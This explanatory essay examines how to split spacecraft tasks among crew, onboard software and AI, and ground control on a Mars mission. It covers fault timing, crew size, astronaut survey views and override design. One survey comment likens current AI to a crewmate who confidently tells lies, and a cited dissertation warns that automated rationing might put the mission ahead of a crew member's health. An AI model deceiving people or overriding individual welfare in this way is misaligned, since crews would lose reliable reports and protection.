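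In *Future Exploration Missions' Tasks Associated with the Risk of Inadequate Design*, Marquez, Adelstein and colleagues (2017) sorted the tasks that people share with automation into four groups: guiding the spacecraft, managing its systems, operating robots and planning the mission. They noted that people usually have longer to respond to a system fault than to a piloting problem. This difference in response time matters more than a task's importance when deciding whether to assign it to the crew or the AI.

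### How long can the decision wait?

Wu and Vera (2019), in *Supporting Crew Autonomy in Deep Space Exploration*, distinguish anomalies by urgency. Some are emergencies with established responses, and some develop so slowly that the crew can confidently leave them to ground control. Critical-system faults with uncertain consequences fall between these, and the crew must start troubleshooting them at once.

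To turn this into a rule, let *H* be the time to effect, *P* the time a crew member needs to respond, and *E* the time it takes to get an answer from Earth and carry it out. All three run from the start of the fault. When Mars is farthest away,

*E* = time to detect the fault + 44 minutes + analysis on the ground + time to carry out the answer

| Time to effect | Who decides |
|---|---|
| *H* shorter than *P* | Automation must act, under rules that people approved beforehand |
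| *H* between *P* and *E* | The crew, with onboard help |
| *H* longer than *E* | Ground control can decide |

*P* is much longer at night. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), a study of airliners with one pilot at the controls, warns that grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. *E* grows as the ship moves away from Earth, and NASA's *Expanding the Human Factors Toolbox* (2025) expects communication blackouts of up to three weeks when the Sun lies between Earth and Mars. Who should handle a fault can therefore depend on the time of day and the date.

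Some rough calculations show where three kinds of fault fall on this scale. Suppose that a module has a volume *V* of 100 cubic metres and a hole of area *A*. Air leaves through the hole at the speed of sound, so the pressure falls by a constant fraction each second. With *V* in cubic metres and *A* in square metres, it halves in about

0.0035 × *V*/*A* seconds

At half of normal pressure, the crew would be as short of oxygen as someone taken suddenly to an altitude of 5,500 metres. A 5-centimetre hole would halve the pressure in 3 minutes, a 1-centimetre hole in about 75 minutes, and a 1-millimetre hole in five days. Real holes have rough edges and leak somewhat more slowly.

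If cooling fails, a 50-kilogram electronics unit that produces 500 watts of heat and has the same specific heat as aluminium will get 30 degrees hotter in 45 minutes. If the water recycler stops and the ship has 300 litres in reserve, four people who each use 3 litres a day will run out in 25 days.

| Fault | Time available | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm hole | 3 minutes | Automation takes the first steps; anyone inside leaves at once |
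| 1 cm hole | 75 minutes | The crew, with onboard help |
| Cooling stops | 45 minutes | The crew, with onboard help |
| Water recycler stops | 25 days | Ground control, unless there is a blackout |

An answer from Earth about the cooling failure would arrive with at most a minute to spare, even if the engineers needed no time to think. But if the crew or the software switches off half the load, the electronics take 90 minutes to heat up by the same amount. A quick, reversible action can therefore give someone better informed enough time to make the next decision.

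A three-week blackout would leave only four days to deal with the water fault after contact returned. With 200 litres in reserve, the crew would run out of water before contact returned. Ground control should therefore give the crew authority over such faults before a blackout begins, and make sure the tanks are full. If the recycler keeps running but lets contaminated water through, the harm could start with the next drink, so the crew should switch tanks immediately.

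In a real emergency, the crew won't know the size of the hole or the cause of the fault, so they won't know *H* precisely. They should plan for the shortest plausible time, start with actions they can undo, and send the readings to Earth in case there is more time than they planned for.

### Dividing nine kinds of task

The next table applies the five criteria to a ship with four astronauts. It is a proposal that no space programme has adopted. "Software" includes ordinary rule-based programs and onboard AI. The practice intervals are rough because the evidence on how quickly astronauts lose skills is weak.

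| Task | Senses | Analyses | Decides | Acts | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine life-support regulation | Software | Software | Software, within limits the crew can change | Software | Run a healthy system by hand every two months |
| Emergency isolation | Software and crew | Software | Software for valves and fans; crew for hatches | Software and crew | Surprise drill every month |
| Monitoring | Software; crew with separate sensors | Software | Software decides when to alert; crew decide what to investigate | Software sends alerts | Short manual check every day |
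| Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault | Software and crew | Crew and AI, separately at first | Crew, or ground control if there is time | Crew, or software with approval | Varied simulated faults every month |
| Docking and landing | Software; crew through windows and cameras | Software | Software, unless the crew intervene | Software; a pilot in reserve | Intensive training in the last weeks before the event |
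| Medical decisions | Crew and instruments | Medical officer, then AI | Patient and medical officer | Crew | Emergency skills every month; other procedures just before use |
| Scheduling | Software and crew | Software | Crew | Crew | Plan a week without software every few months |
| Spacewalks | Software and crew | Software and the crew inside | Crew | Crew | Full rehearsal before each spacewalk |
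| Trading one person's risk against another's | Crew | AI estimates the consequences | Crew, under rules agreed before launch | Crew | Discuss hard cases before launch and during the flight |

Software should regulate cabin air because the task is familiar and adjustments are easy to reverse and to check with a second sensor. An ordinary controller is enough, and it is easier to verify than a learned model. An AI could look for unusual trends without having authority to change anything. The main objection is that a crew who never regulate the air won't know how to when the controller fails. Practicing manual control while the system is working would partly solve this, but it takes crew time and gives them a chance to make mistakes.

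**Emergency isolation.** Software can safely close ventilation valves and stop fans because the crew can easily reverse both. An automatic hatch could trap someone in the leaking module, but a sleeping crew might not reach a hatch within three minutes. The crew can avoid much of this dilemma by closing the hatches to empty modules before going to bed.

**Monitoring.** The International Space Station has had 660 alarms of the kind that calls for immediate action, according to *From Space to Street* (Vera, 2025), a presentation from NASA's Ames Research Center. That is about 29 a year. At the same rate, a Mars crew would have about 72 such alarms in two and a half years, but only about four faults that needed urgent diagnosis. Four people can't watch everything that could set off an alarm, so software has to do most of the monitoring. If the software misses a fault, a daily check with separate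 sensors gives the crew some chance of noticing, but it can cover only a few systems.

**Diagnosis.** Vera lists what flight controllers consider when something fails: how soon it will do harm, what the next worst outcome would be, whether several symptoms have a common cause, and which other signs would confirm their explanation. An AI could answer these questions for every cause it suggests. For example, if cooling fails with a stuck valve, the AI could warn that the next danger after a pump restart is a frozen heat exchanger, and tell the crew which temperature to watch.

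He also notes that written procedures are "one failure deep". They cover a broken pump, but not a broken pump with a false valve reading. The crew should therefore decide what to do when a fault is unfamiliar. A future AI might diagnose such faults better than four generalists, and letting the crew overrule it would then make the result worse. Wu and Vera called people "far superior adaptive problem-solvers" to any foreseeable technology, but they were reporting on a meeting held in 2018, before today's language models. Of the nine rows, this one is the most likely to change as AI improves.

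**Docking and landing.** Software can fly a docking while an astronaut watches for problems that would require backing away. Landing is harder to allocate. The best argument against manual control, as in the dispute over the Starship lander, is that a pilot who has been weightless for months could ruin a landing that was going well. Until somebody measures how often that would happen, the crew should keep a working manual control and train intensively on it shortly before landing.

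**Medicine.** Treatment is often hard to reverse, and the patient's wishes matter, so the patient and the crew's medical officer should decide. The AI can give its opinion after the officer has recorded hers. If an illness develops slowly, doctors on Earth can lead. This arrangement is weakest when the medical officer is the patient, so at least two astronauts need medical training. If both are ill, the other two crew members may do better to follow the AI's treatment plan than their own judgement.

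**Scheduling** looks like the safest task to hand over, because a bad plan is easy to change. A schedule can still put more risk on one person, by always assigning them the night watch or the spacewalks, and a program designed to maximise completed work might cut practice sessions first. Designers should fix the practice hours so that the program cannot remove them, and the crew should approve each weekly plan. Approval could become a formality, so the program should show how it has divided risk, sleep and unpleasant work.

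An astronaut on a spacewalk can't study graphs while holding a tool, so software should monitor the suit readings and warn of problems. People should decide whether to continue, because they know how much the repair matters. Someone in the middle of a difficult repair may want to stay out too long, so the crew can agree beforehand on readings that end the spacewalk without discussion.

In her Colorado State University doctoral dissertation, *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, Anderson (2026) warns that an automated system rationing oxygen, food or water might put the mission ahead of an individual's health. She also imagines software that avoids space debris by choosing a path that adds months to the flight. Software can estimate how much oxygen each option would use, but that estimate doesn't determine who should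 bear the risk.

Astronauts may find it hard to judge fairly when their own lives are at stake. A program might be more impartial, but it would still apply whatever priorities its developers had chosen. The crew can reduce their own bias by agreeing on principles before anyone knows who will be ill or trapped. These principles must say whether the commander has the final word, because the crew may still disagree when the time comes.

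### Three views of how much to automate

According to Vera, NASA Ames aims for onboard systems to automate as much as they safely can. When they can't handle a problem alone, they work with the crew and the ground. The crew act as sensors and adaptive problem solvers, and ground control manages everything that isn't urgent. The nine-task proposal fits this aim, but the word "safely" leaves most of the difficult choices open. For example, two engineers could both accept the aim but disagree about whether software may restart a cooling pump while the whole crew is asleep.

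Others, such as Watson, Johnson and Trevino, want fully autonomous systems on ships far from Earth. Experiments support this view more than its critics usually admit. People get tired, lose skills, approve wrong advice and sometimes reject good advice. If software alone handled unforeseen faults more reliably than a crew assisted by software, leaving the decision to the crew would lead to deaths. But nobody has shown that software alone is more reliable on a crewed ship, and some unforeseen faults will affect the computers.

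Possible crew members are more cautious. For her dissertation, Anderson invited 73 people in NASA's astronaut office and 50 in its office for analog astronauts, who take part in simulated missions on Earth, to complete a survey. Twenty-seven began it and 25 finished, of whom 17 had been analog astronauts and eight had flown in space. They considered four situations: regulating life support, performing routine checks, troubleshooting a carbon dioxide scrubber, and responding to a hull puncture.

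None of the respondents preferred a fully autonomous AI. They most often wanted an "assistant" that carries out commands under supervision, and nearly all wanted humans to be able to override it at any time. In one situation, 92% wanted the AI to work without error at least 99% of the time. They accepted only minimal risk from AI failures in life support, navigation and emergencies, but many accepted more in scientific experiments.

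The sample is small, and the people who replied may have had stronger opinions than those who didn't. Anderson calculates a margin of error of about 17.6 percentage points, but that figure assumes a random sample. Even a random sample of 27 people could include nobody who held the view if about one person in ten held it.

More fundamentally, the survey measured what people want, which may differ from what would keep them safe. An AI that made ten decisions a day with 99% reliability would make a mistake about every ten days. That error rate might be tolerable for scheduling but not for controlling cabin pressure. The wish to supervise the AI also conflicts with the need to act quickly in a large leak, which gives a sleeping crew only 3 minutes.

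The written comments varied more than the totals. One respondent said they would be more comfortable with an AI that demonstrably outperformed people, even if it couldn't explain every decision. Another compared current AI to a crewmate who confidently tells lies and would lose their place on the flight early in training. Experimenters could test whether an AI meets the first respondent's standard, whereas a preference for "assistant" or "autonomous" depends on what each person understands by the word.

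### How few people are enough?

If software does more, a ship might need a smaller crew, but that crew would have less help when the software fails. In 2020, NASA's leaders asked for a way to study crew size, according to *Trade Space Analyses* (Dempsey, Sargent and colleagues, 2024). The NASA Engineering and Safety Center built four models of crew workload and expertise.

In one model of a nine-month journey to Mars, the crew does work that ground control does for the space station. NASA reports that matching the work hours of a four-person station crew would take more than six astronauts. If the extra two people only replace work done on the ground, and the amount of that work stays the same, a crew of four would have about half of their normal working time left. To restore the lost time, automation would have to save as much work as two full-time astronauts do. The estimate assumes tasks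 like those on the station, so a simpler ship might need less.

*Assessing the Number of Crew for Mars Against Trade Space Parameters* (Dempsey, Sargent and colleagues, 2024) also models spacewalks on Mars, with two astronauts working on the surface while crewmates in orbit replace Mission Control. The model uses two and a half hours of a real space station spacewalk. A person's workload counts as unacceptably high if their average score exceeds 40, and as acceptable if the score is below 30 and they are overloaded less than 3% of the time.

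| Combined job in orbit | Average workload, no complex problem | Average workload, one complex problem | Time overloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directing the spacewalk and talking the astronauts through it | 18.9 | 20.8 | 2.2% to 3.5% |
| Monitoring the spacewalk, its tasks and the suits | 42.4 | 52.2 | 11.5% to 24.0% |

The directing job is manageable if the spacewalk is slower and more flexible than those on the station. The monitoring job is too much for one person even when nothing complicated goes wrong. The team concluded that two astronauts in orbit could not support the spacewalk adequately. If the workload score falls in proportion to the work, software would have to remove 29% of the monitoring job on a smooth spacewalk, or 42% when there is a complex problem, to bring the average score below 30. It would also have to reduce the moments of overload.

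Dempsey and colleagues stress that they are not recommending a crew size. A station spacewalk differs from one on Mars, and the spacewalk they modelled went fairly smoothly, so the real workload could be higher.

The fourth model, which concerns expertise, tests what would happen if the crew responded successfully to 90%, 95%, 98% or 99.985% of unforeseen, dangerous failures that leave little time to act. These rates are assumed, not measured. NASA found that only the highest rate brought the chance of losing the crew or the mission below 0.1%. The other three left it above 1%, which the agency rates as very high.

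The required rate is so high because the crew would probably face several such failures. NASA puts the chance of at least one during the transit above 99%, which means an expected number of at least 4.6 if they occur independently. At a success rate *s*, and if every unsuccessful response loses the crew or the mission, the chance of a loss is

1 − e^(−4.6 × (1 − *s*))

| Assumed success rate | Chance of losing the crew or mission |
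|---|---|
| 90% | 37% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 98% | 9% |
| 99.985% | 0.07% |

The estimated number of failures may be too high, since the station's average failure rate would give only 1.3 in nine months. Even with 1.3 failures, a 98% success rate would leave a 2.5% chance of disaster.

Nobody could demonstrate a success rate of 99.985% by testing people, because a crew would have to handle about 20,000 simulated failures in a row without a mistake to show it with 95% confidence. Designers can make more progress by reducing the number of failures that need a quick response. If spare parts and long-lasting safe states gave ground control time to resolve nine in ten failures, and it always succeeded, the crew could keep the risk below 0.1% by handling about 99.8% of the rest. That is still demanding, but demonstrating it would take only about 1,400 successful tests.

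Adding astronauts also has drawbacks. Salotti, Heidmann and Suhir (2014) report in *Crew size impact on the design, risks and cost* that human factors experts consider a crew of three possible and six more appropriate. They argue that each extra person may affect the design, risk and cost of a first mission much more than planners expect. A larger crew needs more food, air and equipment, and more people die if the ship is lost. A fifth astronaut is worth adding only if her skills and spare time reduce the risk more than the larger ship increases it.

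### What airliners show about having one person on watch

Airline research partly tests how few people can safely supervise automation. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Rutten and colleagues studied this idea for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), using interviews, a survey and two sets of simulator experiments. Each period with one pilot at the controls lasted up to 150 minutes.

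The researchers concluded that nobody can currently show that flying with one pilot is as safe as flying with two. This doesn't mean that flying alone is dangerous, and the manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they planned to use. But the study identifies what the second pilot contributes besides flying.

A second pilot can notice that a colleague is unwell. An earlier simulation suggested that pilots detect this in about 90 seconds on average, from signs such as sweating, closed eyes or odd commands. Current sensors do worse, especially when the colleague is only partly impaired. A second pilot also catches mistakes. In one simulator run, a pilot alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and nobody corrected the mistake until the resting pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. Software could check predictable tasks, but not every decision.

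Handovers also caused trouble. The procedure kept a newly woken pilot out of decisions for 15 minutes, and most pilots found this rule hard to follow. Crews said it was difficult to work as a team again after one of them had slept. The experiments didn't find that grogginess harmed performance, but few people took part, so the warning about 35 minutes is based on earlier research.

AINonline's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reports that EASA will need more research and new technology before it can recommend large airliners with a single pilot. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, goes further, saying automation cannot compensate for a missing pilot without compromising safety. The federation has an interest in preserving pilots' jobs, and the study doesn't support such a general claim about future technology.

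Most faults during a long cruise give a spacecraft crew more time to respond than airline pilots have in flight, but the crew can't land at the nearest airport. One astronaut on watch may be enough if automatic responses can keep the ship safe until the others have woken up and understood the situation. If they need 35 minutes to wake up and 10 minutes for a briefing, the ship's safe states must last at least 45 minutes. Otherwise, two people should be awake, or the software needs authority to do more.

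### What the allocation must specify before launch

For each function, designers need to write down who has authority, how to override the software, what happens at a handover, how much practice the crew need, and how the ship works with the AI switched off. A chart that only assigns "cooling" to software and "diagnosis" to the crew leaves too much to settle in an emergency. An entry for the cooling pump might look like this, with illustrative numbers.

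| Item | Entry for the cooling pump |
|---|---|
| Authority | Software may stop the pump without asking. An astronaut decides whether to restart it. If nobody responds within 15 minutes, software may restart it once, provided that a separate sensor shows the heat exchanger is well above freezing |
| Override | Anyone aboard can stop the pump from a panel that does not depend on the AI, and can block automatic restarts during a repair |
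| Handover | The screen shows the last day's temperatures, valve commands and automatic actions. The astronaut taking over says aloud that she is in charge |
| Practice | Two astronauts each spend an hour a month on simulated failures, some with a false valve reading |
| AI switched off | The ordinary controller still protects the loop. The crew check four temperatures every hour and use stored procedures |

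The authority entry should specify who makes decisions when the whole crew is asleep, when a communications blackout prevents Earth from replying, or when the commander is ill. Otherwise, the software could wait for approval from someone who is unconscious, or two people could give it conflicting orders.

An override must keep an action blocked until the crew removes the block. Otherwise, while an astronaut is replacing a fan, the software could detect that the air has stopped moving and start the fan again. Vera lists the ability to inhibit automation among the technologies that crews still need. Someone might forget to remove the block after the repair, so it should remain visible and the software should remind the crew about it.

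At a handover, the person taking control needs to know what has happened and what the software has already tried. Rutten and colleagues recommend giving a returning pilot a summary of how the important readings have changed, so she can start catching up before the briefing. On a spacecraft, the summary should include the original measurements as well as the AI's explanation.

Mission plans should make someone responsible for the crew's practice hours as well as setting how many there are. If cancelling them requires the commander's approval, the crew are less likely to lose them all in a busy month. The crew should also practise with the version of the AI they will fly with. One of Anderson's respondents suggested freezing the software before the flight so that the copies on Earth and aboard stay identical. This would make ground tests more useful, but it would also leave in place any faults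 that engineers found after launch. A compromise is to allow only updates that ground control has tested and the crew have tried out.

If the AI has been doing the work of two people, switching it off would leave the crew to take on that work just when something was wrong. Designers should decide in advance which experiments, inspections and repairs will stop when the AI is off, and keep essential protection on separate, simpler computers. They also need to say who may turn the AI off, who may turn it back on, and what evidence would justify trusting it again.

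The crew can practice running the ship without the AI for a day every few months, while everything is working. If they can't keep up on a quiet day, they won't manage during a real fault. The designers would then have to move some of the AI's work to simpler software or plan a less ambitious mission. A simulated mission on Earth would cost less and reveal the problem while the designers can still change the ship.
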